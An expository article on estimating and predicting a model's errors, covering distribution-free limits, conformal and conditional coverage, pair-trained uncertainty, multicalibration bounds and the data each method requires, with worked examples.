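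$$\mathbb{E}[(Y_1-g)(Y_2-g)] = (Q-g)^2$$

If an input has two independent marks, the product $(Y_1-g)(Y_2-g)$ averages $(Q-g)^2$, the squared error of the guess. With a single mark, the average of $(Y-g)^2$ is $(Q-g)^2 + Q(1-Q)$, which mixes the error with the noise. If the guess is 0.9 everywhere, the product averages 0 under the even source and 0.09 under the patchwork source, so enough pairs of marks will distinguish the two sources.

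Lee and Barber's procedure uses half of the data to learn a guess for each input, then finds inputs that repeat in the other half. It estimates the error of its guesses on those inputs and uses that estimate to set one margin for all guesses, including those for inputs it has never seen. This works because chance decides which inputs repeat, so the error on them is evidence about the error elsewhere.

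The same reasoning explains the fourth root. If the guess of 0.9 is right, the average product over 5,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.0013. A mean squared error of 0.0025, or a typical error of 0.05, could therefore go undetected. With 100 times as many pairs, the standard error would fall by a factor of 10, but the typical error that could go undetected would fall only by a factor of about 3.

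The scale in the table is not the width itself, because it leaves out constants. The full lower bound is

$$\text{average width} \ge \tfrac{1}{3}\,\sigma_\beta^2\,(\gamma-\alpha-\beta)^{1.5}\,\min\left\{\frac{M_\gamma^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}},\,1\right\}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of inputs on which the interval may miss, and $M_\gamma$ is the number of inputs needed to cover a share $1-\gamma$ of the source. The variance of the marks is at least $\sigma_\beta^2$ on all but a share $\beta$ of inputs. The bound holds for any positive $\beta$ and any $\gamma$ above $\alpha+\beta$.

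If a model is right 90% of the time on each of 100 million equally common inputs, the best choice of $\gamma$ gives a minimum width of about 0.0012 for a 90% interval. This bound is probably far too low, since for inputs that never recur, the same formula gives 0.026, while Barber's exact answer is 0.50.

The constants in the procedure, by contrast, are too large to give a useful interval for the same example. The margin is about 13 on either side of the guess, even if the guess is perfect. Rates only run from 0 to 1, so the interval would cover every possible rate. Barber's earlier interval is narrower, at about 0.5 wide, and doesn't need repeated inputs. The best achievable width for this example is therefore somewhere between 0.001 and 0.5. Lee and Barber leave a practical algorithm to future work.

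They also show that the problem gets no easier when outcomes are restricted to ones and zeros, or when we know exactly how common each input is. A hospital therefore can't lower the bound by collecting millions of unlabeled scans. Photographs and scans almost never recur pixel for pixel, so $M$ is effectively infinite for them. Short questions put to a language model might recur often enough to help.

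### Guarantees for each person

A model could give a range likely to contain the outcome instead of estimating a rate. The main method is conformal prediction. In its simplest form, it measures the model's errors on held-out data, finds the size that 95% of them stay below, and puts a margin of that size around each new prediction. The range then contains the outcome at least 95% of the time on average. This holds for any model and any data source, provided the new cases come from the same source as the held-out data.

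*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) explains why being right on average may not be enough. Suppose a doctor gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10–15 mmHg. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25. Ideally, each patient's range would have a 95% chance of being right given everything the doctor knows about them. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible without assumptions when inputs are continuous, unless the ranges have infinite average length.

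Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this is nearly the same problem as estimating a success rate. If we count each range that misses the outcome as an error, a guarantee for every patient means that the error rate is at most 5% at every input. Certifying that would require an error predictor with a reliable margin of error.

Barber and colleagues then tried a weaker guarantee, which requires 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A method can achieve this trivially by making its ranges wide enough to miss for only 0.5% of all patients. Even if every miss falls within one such group, that group's miss rate can't exceed 5%. The researchers proved that no method can do essentially better. For normally distributed errors, going from 95% to 99.5% coverage makes every range about 43% wider, which may be tolerable. But it widens the ranges of easy and hard patients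 alike, so it doesn't help a doctor tell them apart.

The guarantee becomes useful when someone limits the collection of groups in advance, for example to groups of patients similar to a given one. How limited the collection must be depends on its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can separate in every possible way. The collection of all balls in $d$-dimensional space has VC dimension $d+1$. Barber and colleagues' method finds the margin each group would need and gives each patient the widest margin among their groups. These margins are close to the best of this kind if the VC dimension is well below $\delta n/\log^2 n$, where $n$ is the number of held-out examples and $\delta$ is the smallest group's share. With a million held-out examples and $\delta = 0.1$, this threshold is about 500, ignoring constants.

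*Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) gives a guarantee that is stronger than one for the average over all inputs but weaker than one for each individual input. It averages the miss rate over a neighbourhood or some other weighting of inputs, then limits the overall size of this local rate, usually its root mean square. The guarantee is exact for finite data and needs no assumptions about the source of the data.

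For example, if the local miss rates average 10%, up to half of the neighbourhoods could have a miss rate of 20% or more, but at most a quarter could if the root mean square of the rates is 10%. In Lee and Ren's experiments, the ranges were no wider than ordinary conformal ranges where the ordinary ones already worked well locally. You still can't tell from the guarantee which neighbourhoods have high miss rates.

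### What smoothness buys

The obvious objection to these results is that real problems have structure. The patchwork source is atypical, because a model's chance of success usually changes gradually from one kind of input to the next. When it does, similar inputs can stand in for repeated ones.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that an interval for the average success rate in a fixed region around an input is valid for any source. With 1,000 held-out examples in the region, a simple 90% interval has a margin of about 0.04 on either side. An assumption is needed only to treat the region's average as the success rate of the input at its centre.

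How much data this takes depends on the smoothness $b$ and the number of dimensions $d$. A smoothness of 1 means that the rate changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance. Suppose we average over all examples within a distance $r$. The average can differ from the rate at the centre by about $r^b$. The region contains about $nr^d$ examples, so the noise is about $1/\sqrt{nr^d}$. Balancing the two gives a width that scales as

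$$n^{-b/(2b+d)}$$

To halve the width, the amount of data has to grow by a factor of $2^{(2b+d)/b}$:

| Dimensions $d$ | Smoothness 1 | Smoothness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 128 | 23 |
| 20 | 4.2 million | 4,096 |

A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, counting each colour value as one. Smoothness in the raw pixels therefore can't explain why error prediction works on photographs.

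The data also can't confirm that the assumption holds. Barber reviews earlier work showing that if we know only a minimum smoothness $b_0$, extra smoothness can't narrow an interval for one particular input. It can narrow an interval that has to be right only for most inputs, but only up to a smoothness of $2b_0$. With no minimum, the impossibility theorem applies again. Smoothness also may not hold here, because a classifier's answer changes abruptly at the border between two categories. If the labels are certain, its success rate can jump from 1 to 0 there.

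Low dimension is a more promising kind of structure. Barber notes that if the data lie on a surface with $d_0$ dimensions inside a larger space, $d_0$ may replace $d$ in the rate. A neural network turns a photograph into a list of learned features, which may vary in only a few important ways. Reducing 20 dimensions to five would cut the factor in the first column of the table from 4.2 million to 128. If the success rate follows a simple formula, such as a logistic regression with 20 inputs, halving the error would take only four times the data.

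An error predictor that sees only the model's confidence has a one-dimensional problem, but it may pay for the extra precision in grouping loss.

### Why single marks cannot train honest uncertainty

Perhaps the error predictor could learn to output its own margin of error. It would give a distribution over possible success rates, called a second-order prediction, instead of a single probability. The distribution might be concentrated near 0.9, or it might put a 90% chance on a rate of 1 and a 10% chance on a rate of 0. Both distributions give the model a 90% chance of being right, but in the first the rate is nearly certain and the outcome is not, while in the second the rate itself is uncertain.

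Several methods train networks to make such predictions from ordinary data by minimising a chosen penalty. Many of these methods do not reward a model for accurately estimating its uncertainty, according to *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), which summarises a result from *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023).

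Suppose the error predictor can't tell one scan from another, so it makes the same report for all of them. Under the even source, the honest report is that the rate is 0.9, while under the patchwork source the honest report is that the rate is probably 1 but might be 0. Any penalty has to compare the report with a single mark, and 90% of the marks are 1 under both sources. Every report therefore has the same average penalty under both, so training favours the same report for each source, and that report can't be honest for both.

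A proper scoring rule avoids this problem for ordinary probabilities because the model has to predict the average of the marks. Having a single mark for each input gives no comparable information about how the rate varies among inputs that look alike to the predictor.

### Two independent answers per input

A second label for the same input supplies the missing information. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance that a broken bone needs a cast. Either every X-ray that gets this prediction is ambiguous, or half clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half clearly show one that doesn't. With one doctor's label per X-ray, the two cases look the same. If two doctors label each X-ray independently, they disagree on about half of the X-rays in the first case and none in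 the second.

Johnson and colleagues turned this into a training method. Their model learns to predict two independent answers to the same input, and it may look at one while predicting the other. If it already knows the true probabilities, looking doesn't help. If looking changes its prediction, it was missing something about the input. For a right-or-wrong mark, the expected squared error of the predicted success rate is

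$$V = p\,(p' - p)$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance that an answer is right and $p'$ is that chance after seeing another right answer to the same input. Under the even source, both are 0.9 and $V$ is 0. Under the patchwork source, one right answer guarantees another, so $p'$ is 1 and $V$ is 0.09, a typical error of 0.3.

This formula is correct if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated. If they are not, held-out pairs can be used to correct $V$ by multiplying the two errors in each pair, as Lee and Barber do with repeated inputs. Johnson and colleagues proved that the resulting intervals are valid for any source, so Barber's impossibility theorem doesn't apply when every input comes with two independent marks. If the corrected $V$ is 0.0004, for instance, a 90% interval extends about 0.06 on either side. The guarantee still holds only on average over new inputs, not for each one.

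They tested the method on 10,000 small, sometimes ambiguous images, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. They also made a harder version with extra categories and scrambled pixels. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with its actual squared error, summed over the categories.

| Method | Expected error | Actual error | Expected, harder version | Actual, harder version |
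|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Network that assumes certain labels | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

The ensemble measures uncertainty by how much its separately trained networks disagree. On the harder version of the images, its actual error nearly tripled but its expected error stayed the same, because the networks made similar mistakes and agreed with one another. The evidential network is trained on single labels to output a distribution over probabilities. The pair-trained network was as accurate as the ensemble on the original images, so its better estimates of its own error did not make its answers less accurate.

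The method also worked on text, though less cleanly. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to make true statements about the digits of π. To filter its statements, they replaced $V$ with a ratio, dividing the probability the model first gave a statement by the probability it gave after seeing the same statement as another answer. The ratio is 1 if the first probability is already correct and lower if seeing the other answer helps. Keeping only statements with a ratio close to 1 let through more statements, with fewer false ones, than other common filters. The ratio should never exceed 1, but in rare cases, mostly malformed statements, it reached about 10,000 or more because the model's predictions of pairs were badly calibrated there.

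Ahdritz and colleagues show that two marks per input are enough to estimate the variance of success rates. They also show that more marks improve the predicted distribution of rates, with the remaining error shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ for $k$ marks per input. The amount of data their simplest method needs grows as the number of possible labels to the power $k$, which favours error prediction because it has only two labels, right and wrong.

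If there is an answer key, independent marks are easy to collect for a language model, because it can attempt each training question many times. An error predictor trained on those attempts could distinguish a new question that the model solves half the time from one that it either always or never solves. If a classifier's answers are fixed and its labels are certain, a second mark adds nothing because it always equals the first. All of the error predictor's uncertainty is then its own ignorance, and $V$ is $p(1-p)$. The last network in the table uses that formula. It overstated its error on these images because people disagreed about how to label them.

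Some outcomes happen only once. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of health outcomes. If a model predicts whether a patient will recover from an operation, its prediction can be checked against only one result for that patient. They regard this limit as inherent in the task. If a predictor can't tell certain patients apart, single outcomes will never show whether those patients all had the same chance of recovery.

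## When a trained error predictor can beat the model's own confidence

An error predictor is useful if it improves on the information users already have, even if it doesn't reveal the true success rate on each input. A model that gives probabilities already provides an estimate of its own error. Gollakota and colleagues proved that a trained error predictor can beat this estimate only if the model is miscalibrated on some group of inputs that the error predictor can identify. Anyone who finds such a group can also use it to correct the model's probabilities, and the error predictor then adds nothing to the corrected model's own estimate.

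### The self-estimate and the advantage

Suppose a model predicts whether patients will recover from an operation and gives every patient a 0.7 chance. If the 0.7 is correct, the expected squared loss is 0.21. This is the model's self-estimate, the loss it should expect if its own probabilities are true. For a forecast $p$ under squared loss, the self-estimate is

$$s = p(1-p)$$

The expected loss implied by a model's own confidence can be calculated without any training. For log loss, it is the entropy of the forecast, which is 0.61 at $p = 0.7$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, it is one minus the confidence, or 0.3 here.

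Suppose half of the patients are under 60 and recover 90% of the time, while the other half are older and recover 50% of the time. The overall rate is 70%, so the model is perfectly calibrated.

| | Under 60 | 60 and over | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| True recovery rate | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Self-estimate of the loss | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| True expected loss | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

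The self-estimate is right on average but wrong in both age groups. An error predictor that sees each patient's age can learn the values 0.13 and 0.29 from past cases. Gollakota and colleagues define its advantage as the reduction in mean squared error when it predicts the loss in place of the self-estimate:

$$\text{adv}(e) = \mathbb{E}[(\ell - s)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(\ell - e)^2]$$

Here $\ell$ is the actual loss on an input and $e$ is the error predictor's estimate of it. The self-estimate is off by 0.08 in each age group, so the advantage is 0.08² = 0.0064. The self-estimate's mean squared error is 0.0336, so the error predictor removes about 19% of it. Some error would remain in any case, because even the best possible estimate can't predict which individual patients will recover.

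Someone who has discovered the two age groups could instead change the forecasts to 0.9 and 0.5. The model's average loss then falls from 0.21 to 0.17, and this reduction of 0.04 is the original model's grouping loss. The new self-estimates, 0.09 and 0.25, equal the true expected losses, so an error predictor based on age no longer has any advantage.

### Multicalibration

The original model is calibrated over all patients but not within either age group. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a fairness condition to address cases such as a lender that predicts the same low chance of repayment for everyone in a poor community. The forecast may be right on average, but it harms the members who would repay.

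A model is multicalibrated if, within every group in the collection, members who receive the same forecast have an outcome rate close to that forecast. The formal definition lets the rate differ from the forecast by up to a tolerance $\alpha$ and lets the condition fail for a share $\alpha$ of each group.

Only a perfect predictor is calibrated on every possible group, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit the groups to fairly large ones that a simple computation can pick out in advance, such as those defined by a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree.

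Gollakota and colleagues use a more flexible version, in which a weight function $c$ gives each input a number between −1 and 1. The multicalibration error is the largest value of

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[(y-p)\,c(x)]\,\bigr|$$

over a collection of weight functions, where $y$ is the outcome. A weight of 1 for patients under 60 and 0 for everyone else picks out the younger patients. Their forecasts are 0.2 too low and they are half of all patients, so the error is 0.1. Changing the older patients' weight to −1 raises it to 0.2, because their forecasts are 0.2 too high and both mistakes now count.

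### The two-sided bound

For any collection $\mathcal{F}$ of error predictors, Gollakota and colleagues proved that

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max_{e\in\mathcal{F}}\text{adv}(e)\;\le\;\text{multicalibration error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\max_{e\in\mathcal{F}'}\text{adv}(e)}$$

$\mathcal{F}'$ is a slightly larger collection that also contains mixtures of each error predictor with the self-estimate. The weight functions come from the error predictors. For squared loss, each one is $(e-s)(1-2p)$, so it gives weight to inputs where the error predictor $e$ and the self-estimate $s$ disagree.

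If the multicalibration error is 0.01, for example, no error predictor in $\mathcal{F}$ has an advantage above 0.02, and at least one in $\mathcal{F}'$ has an advantage of 0.0001 or more. These bounds are far apart, but together they imply that an advantage is possible exactly when the multicalibration error is positive.

The proof for squared loss depends on one identity, which is easy to check by setting $y$ to 0 and then to 1:

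$$(y-p)^2 - p(1-p) = (1-2p)(y-p)$$

The left side is the error in the self-estimate. The right side is the error in the forecast, multiplied by a number that anyone can calculate from the forecast. Finding inputs where the self-estimate is too high or too low therefore amounts to finding inputs where the forecast is too high or too low.

1. Let $r = \ell - s$ be the error in the self-estimate, and let $d = e - s$ be the change that the error predictor makes to it. Expanding the squares gives an advantage of $2\,\mathbb{E}[dr] - \mathbb{E}[d^2]$, which is at most $2\,\mathbb{E}[dr]$.
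2. By the identity, $\mathbb{E}[dr]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[d(1-2p)(y-p)]$. An error predictor with an advantage therefore reveals a multicalibration error of at least half that size, with $d(1-2p)$ as the weight function. This proves the left side of the bound.
3. For the right side, start from a known miscalibration, in the form of a function $d$ between −1 and 1 for which $\mathbb{E}[dr] = \beta > 0$. Use $s + \beta d$ as the error predictor. Its advantage is $2\beta^2 - \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}[d^2]$, which is at least $\beta^2$.

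In the example, let $d$ be −1 for patients under 60 and 1 for older ones. Then $\beta$ is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Step 3 lowers the estimated loss by 0.08 for the younger patients and raises it by 0.08 for the older ones, which gives the true values of 0.13 and 0.29.

The bound also shows how much an error predictor's success depends on its inputs. If it is given only the model's forecast, it can gain an advantage only from ordinary miscalibration, such as general overconfidence. To beat a calibrated model, it needs more information, such as the model's input, the features the model computed from that input, or information from elsewhere.

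### Why success undermines itself

An error predictor with an advantage also contains instructions for correcting the model. Under squared loss, the expected loss changes in a straight line with the true rate, so an estimated loss $e$ converts directly into a new forecast:

$$q = p + \frac{e - p(1-p)}{1-2p}$$

For patients under 60, this gives 0.7 + (0.13 − 0.21)/(−0.4) = 0.9, and for older patients it gives 0.5. With a less accurate error predictor, it would be safer to move the forecasts only part of the way toward these values, or to measure the outcome rate directly in the groups the predictor flags.

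Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had already shown that such corrections improve forecasts. Their procedure, much like the one for reconciling two error predictors, repeatedly shifts forecasts to match the outcome rate in a group. If the final model is also calibrated within each range of the original forecasts, the forecasts' mean squared distance from the true rates falls by at least the mean squared change in the forecasts, $D$, minus a small tolerance. In the example, every forecast moves by 0.2, so $D$ is 0.04, which matches the fall in the loss from 0.21 to 0.17.

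Gollakota and colleagues therefore conclude that an error predictor should have little advantage over a well-trained model's self-estimate. This also applies to networks with a second output that predicts the loss. If that output clearly beats the self-estimate at the end of training, the main output can still be improved.

But improving the model's probabilities may not change its answers. Suppose the model answers "will recover" whenever its forecast is at least 0.5. In the example, it gives that answer for every patient before and after the correction, so its accuracy stays at 70%. If the older patients' recovery rate were 40%, their corrected forecast would fall below 0.5. The model would then answer "will not recover" for them, and its accuracy among them would rise from 40% to 60%.

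Error prediction can therefore still be useful. A hospital deciding which answers to check gets the same help from an error predictor as from a corrected confidence, because both separate the older patients from the younger ones. The correction has a practical advantage when several people use the same model but care about different losses, because nobody has to train a separate error predictor for each loss. Gollakota and colleagues prove that a single model's self-estimates can nearly match the best error predictor in a given collection for every proper loss that changes gradually with the forecast, all at once.

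### The blind spot at 0.5

A forecast of 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25 whether the outcome is 1 or 0. The model's own estimate of its loss is also 0.25, so no error predictor can improve on it. This is true even if the model forecasts 0.5 for every input when half of the inputs are certain to have outcome 1 and the other half are certain to have outcome 0. An error predictor for squared loss therefore can't detect that such a model is uninformative.

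This happens because the factor $1-2p$ in the formulas is zero at 0.5. Forecasts near 0.5 are almost as hard to audit. If the model in the age example gave everyone 0.55 and the true rates were 0.75 and 0.35, the forecasts would still be off by 0.2, but the advantage would be only 0.0004 instead of 0.0064. Log loss has the same weakness at 0.5. Gollakota and colleagues suggest auditing a model with several losses that have this weakness at different forecast values.

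The simplest loss, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, has no blind spot because it always depends on the outcome. If the uninformative model always answers "1", it is right on half of the inputs. An error predictor trained on whether each answer was right could learn to separate the right answers from the wrong ones, for an advantage of 0.25. Gollakota and colleagues extend their theorem to losses of this kind, provided that systematically replacing one answer with another would not reduce the model's average loss.

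### When a separate predictor still pays

The case for a separate error predictor is strongest when it has information the model doesn't use. Gollakota and colleagues describe a model trained on X-rays from several hospitals. A hospital that uses it may also have a doctor's observations and each patient's medical history. Even if the model is multicalibrated on everything that can be computed from the X-ray, it may be miscalibrated on patients with a particular history. The extra information could also come from a large pretrained model that extracts different features from the same X-ray. In either case, the hospital could use the information both to predict the model's errors and to correct its forecasts.

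A separate error predictor may also help users who cannot retrain the model, perhaps because they lack the computing power or access to its weights. The case for one is stronger if the provider reveals only the answer, because users then have no self-estimate to start from. If the provider also reveals the model's probabilities, users can correct them with the formula above instead.

Some models give no probability. For example, a model that outlines objects in photographs doesn't necessarily estimate how accurate each outline is, which is why Segment Anything, a widely used one, includes a trained predictor of outline quality. A forecast of 18 degrees also contains no estimate of its own error. Even a classifier has no self-estimate until it has run, so the theorem doesn't rule out using a predictor that needs little compute to decide whether to run a model that needs much more.

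An error predictor with more computing power than the model can also find groups that the model missed. A logistic regression that adds up separate effects of age and weight can't represent a risk that is high only for patients who are both old and underweight, but a decision tree can. However, anyone who can run the more powerful predictor on every input could usually use it to make the forecasts instead. When the error predictor is weaker than the model, giving it the model's internal features helps because it could not compute them itself.

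Computing power also limits which miscalibrated groups an error predictor can find. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that achieving multicalibration on a collection of groups is about as hard as a standard learning problem. In that problem, an algorithm must find a rule slightly better than chance whenever the collection contains one that is clearly better. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can do this for many rich collections, so a model may be badly miscalibrated on a group that no practical error predictor can find.

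### Experiments on tabular data

Gollakota and colleagues tested the theory on two public tabular datasets, reusing a setup from *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (Hansen, Devic and colleagues, 2024). The first dataset covers 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, and the task is to predict who will default. The second covers 45,000 marketing calls by a Portuguese bank, and the task is to predict which customers will open a term deposit.

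The researchers trained six kinds of base model on each dataset, and four kinds of error predictor for each base model: a decision tree, boosted trees, a support vector regression and a small neural network. Each predictor received the input and the base model's forecast and learned to predict the squared loss. To measure multicalibration, they defined 13 groups of credit card customers and 15 groups of bank customers, using combinations of features such as education, occupation and gender. They then took the calibration error of the worst group, using a smoothed ECE that needs no bins.

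The error predictors had a larger advantage over base models with a larger worst-group error, as the theory predicts. The pattern held for all four kinds of error predictor. The researchers then looked at each group separately, using only the neural network as the error predictor. The results divided the base models into two sets:

| Base models | Calibration | Advantage of the error predictor |
|---|---|---|
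| Naive Bayes, support vector machine, decision tree | Poor | Larger in groups with a larger calibration error |
| Logistic regression, random forest, neural network | Good | Negligible, even within groups |

These results fit the theorem, but an error predictor can easily beat a model with poor overall calibration without finding any differences between groups. Hansen and colleagues compared multicalibration with isotonic regression, a standard correction that adjusts the scores without using the groups. On the same credit card data, isotonic regression reduced the worst-group error of naive Bayes and the support vector machine about as much as the best multicalibration method did. Much of the error predictors' advantage over those two models may therefore have come from correcting overall miscalibration.

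The negligible advantage over the well-calibrated models is more informative, because the error predictors could find any group, including ones not on the researchers' lists. But the datasets are small, with fairly few columns, and a larger dataset might reveal groups that these could not. The experiments also had no distribution shift. A model can be multicalibrated on one hospital's patients and badly miscalibrated on another's, and neither the theorem nor these experiments shows how well an error predictor trained at the first hospital would work at the second.

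An error predictor may have more room to improve on the confidence of larger models. Hansen and colleagues also applied multicalibration to six combinations of neural network and image or text dataset, and it reduced the worst-group error in five of them. In a network that detects tumours in images of lymph node tissue, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Groups did not always explain the improvement. For a language model that detects toxic comments, multicalibration cut the error from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression, which doesn't use groups, cut it to 0.032.

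### A test on image classifiers

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, applied the same idea to photographs. They trained image classifiers on 80% of the training data and used the other 20% to train a small network to predict a classifier's errors from its internal features. For both right and wrong answers, they compared the network's predictions with the error estimate implied by the classifier's confidence (one minus the confidence).

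With ten categories of photograph, the error predictor's advantage hardly changed as the classifier trained. It grew substantially with 100 categories and on a dataset of car models. Temperature scaling did not prevent this growth, but averaging the probabilities of five separately trained networks did. The averaged confidence seems to capture most of what the error predictor would otherwise have added. However, Rabanser and Papernot plot only the change in the advantage since the first pass through the training data, so even where it hardly changed, the error predictor could have had an advantage from the start.

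They go too far in concluding that when an error predictor can't beat the self-estimate, the confidence ranks right and wrong answers almost as well as possible. The test covers only the groups that a small network can identify from the classifier's own features, so it would miss errors scattered like those of the patchwork source.

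## How many distinct groups a dataset supplies

An error predictor can beat a model's confidence only by finding groups of inputs where that confidence is too high or too low. It needs enough graded answers in each group to tell a real difference in accuracy from chance. Even a large dataset has enough graded answers for only a limited number of separate groups, and far fewer if the groups have to differ in kind.

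### Labels needed per group

Suppose someone tests a model on $n$ random inputs from a group in which its true accuracy is $p$. About 95% of the time, the measured accuracy will fall within a margin $w$ of the true one if

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

Estimating accuracy with a margin of 5 percentage points takes 385 labels when the accuracy is 50%, the worst case, and 139 when it is 90%. Halving the margin quadruples both numbers.

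If each group needs 385 labels, 50,000 labels are enough for about 130 separate groups, and 1 million for about 2,600. Seven yes/no facts about each input define 128 groups, and 12 define 4,096. A million labels are therefore too few to measure the model's accuracy on every combination of 12 facts, even if all the combinations are equally common.

These figures are also optimistic, because a 95% margin misses the true accuracy one time in 20. That would be about 130 of the 2,600 groups, and a search for groups with unusual accuracy will tend to pick those. For all the margins to hold at once with 95% probability, each group needs about 1,560 labels, so a million labels cover only about 640 groups.

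Rare errors take more labels to measure, because a margin of 5 points is too wide to be informative for a model that is wrong 1% of the time. Measuring that error rate to within half a point takes about 1,500 labels, of which about 15 will be errors. For an error rate of 0.1%, the same relative precision takes about 15,000 labels, again with about 15 errors. The number of errors in the dataset therefore limits how many groups it can supply. If a model is wrong on 1% of a million inputs, its 10,000 errors are enough for about 650 groups. A better model makes fewer errors on the same inputs, so its error rate can be measured in fewer groups.

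### Groups that share data

So far each label has counted towards only one group. But groups can overlap, so a single scan can count towards the model's accuracy on women, on people over 65 and on portable scans.

A dataset can supply many more groups when the groups share data. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 scans, each described by 20 independent yes/no facts, with both answers equally common. Fixing the answers to any four facts picks out a group of about 3,125 scans. There are 77,520 such groups, more than there are scans, and the hospital can still measure the accuracy in all of them at once to within 5 percentage points.

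However, these groups are far from distinct. In this example, all 77,520 accuracies can be calculated from 6,196 numbers: the overall accuracy, the effect of each single fact, and the extra effects of each pair, triple and set of four. The groups are also broad, since each contains a sixteenth of the scans.

Sharing helps much less with narrow groups. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, but only 70% of the time when ten particular facts coincide. About 49 of the 50,000 scans will have that combination. There are 189 million ways to fix the values of ten facts, and even if the model's true accuracy were 90% in every one of those groups, about 10,000 of them would show 70% or less by chance. An error predictor couldn't distinguish the real group from these without some other information.

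### What multicalibration costs

Collina and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, worked out how many labelled examples it takes to calibrate a model within every chosen group at once. Reducing the error to $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ examples, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for plain calibration. For an error of 0.01, that means about a million examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

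Plain calibration needs few labels because a forecaster can measure the overall accuracy once and report it for every input, like the flat model described earlier. Multicalibration can rule this out. The hardest case that Collina and colleagues construct has roughly $1/\varepsilon$ different inputs, whose success rates rise in small, slightly irregular steps. The groups are chosen so that a forecaster with a small error in all of them must also have nearly the right rate for most inputs. Measuring one rate to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels, so measuring $1/\varepsilon$ of them takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$, the same multiplication of groups by labels per group as before.

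The matching method restricts the forecasts to $K$ different values. Rounding to those values causes an error of about $1/K$, and noise in $n$ examples causes an error of about $\sqrt{K/n}$. The two errors are equal when $K$ is about $n^{1/3}$, which makes the total error about $n^{-1/3}$.

The number of groups adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of examples needed, so going from a thousand groups to a million doubles that factor. This formalizes the point that groups can share data. The bound is also a large improvement on the first multicalibration algorithm, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, whose guarantee requires about $\varepsilon^{-7}$ examples under the same measure of error.

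The result comes with several conditions:

- The examples must be independent and come from the same source as the inputs the predictor will meet in use.
- Someone must choose a finite collection of groups beforehand.
- The exponent of 3 applies when the number of groups may grow as the target error shrinks. If the number stays fixed, the requirement returns to $\varepsilon^{-2}$, because $k$ groups divide the inputs into at most $2^k$ cells and a forecaster can measure the rate in each. With ten groups, that could still mean 1,024 cells.
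- The method that achieves $\varepsilon^{-3}$ may choose its forecast for an input partly at random.

An error predictor that estimates more than one quantity needs even more data. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, studied forecasts of $k$ linked quantities, such as an average and the variance around it. When $k$ is at least two, forecasts with an error tolerance of $\varepsilon$ need about $\varepsilon^{-(k+2)}$ examples. Predicting both the average size of a model's errors and their variance to within 0.01 could therefore take roughly 100 million examples.

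The guarantee is also weak for small groups, because the error weights each group's average gap between forecast and outcome by the group's share of all inputs. With a total error of 0.01, the average gap can be at most 2 points in a group that makes up half of the inputs and 10 points in one that makes up a tenth. In a group that makes up 1%, the limit is 100 points, so nothing is guaranteed. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points in that group would require a total error of 0.0005, which would take about 8 billion examples in the hardest case.

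Adding groups therefore requires little extra data only if the groups are large, and many large groups have to overlap. At most ten non-overlapping groups can each contain a tenth of the inputs.

### When each kind of input is one example

An error predictor must sometimes work on kinds of input that were not in its training data, such as scans from a new hospital. To do this, it has to learn how the model's accuracy depends on a hospital's features, such as its scanners and patients. Each hospital is a single training example for that purpose, however many scans it provides.

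*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets divided into "domains" of this sort. One of them, Camelyon17, has 455,954 images of tissue from five hospitals. That is enough to measure a classifier's accuracy at each hospital to within a fraction of a point, but it gives an error predictor only five accuracies to learn from. The split listed in *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (2024) has three hospitals for training and one for testing. With only three training hospitals, differences in scanners, tissue preparation or patients' ages could each fully explain the accuracies.

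Domains also limit how precisely anyone can estimate a model's average accuracy over all domains, including new ones. Suppose there are $n$ examples in $D$ domains of equal size. The variance of the measured average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{\rho}{D} + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single mark, and $\rho$ is the within-domain correlation, the share of that variance due to differences between domains. If the average accuracy is 80% and $\rho$ is 0.1, the domains' accuracies typically differ from the average by about 13 points.

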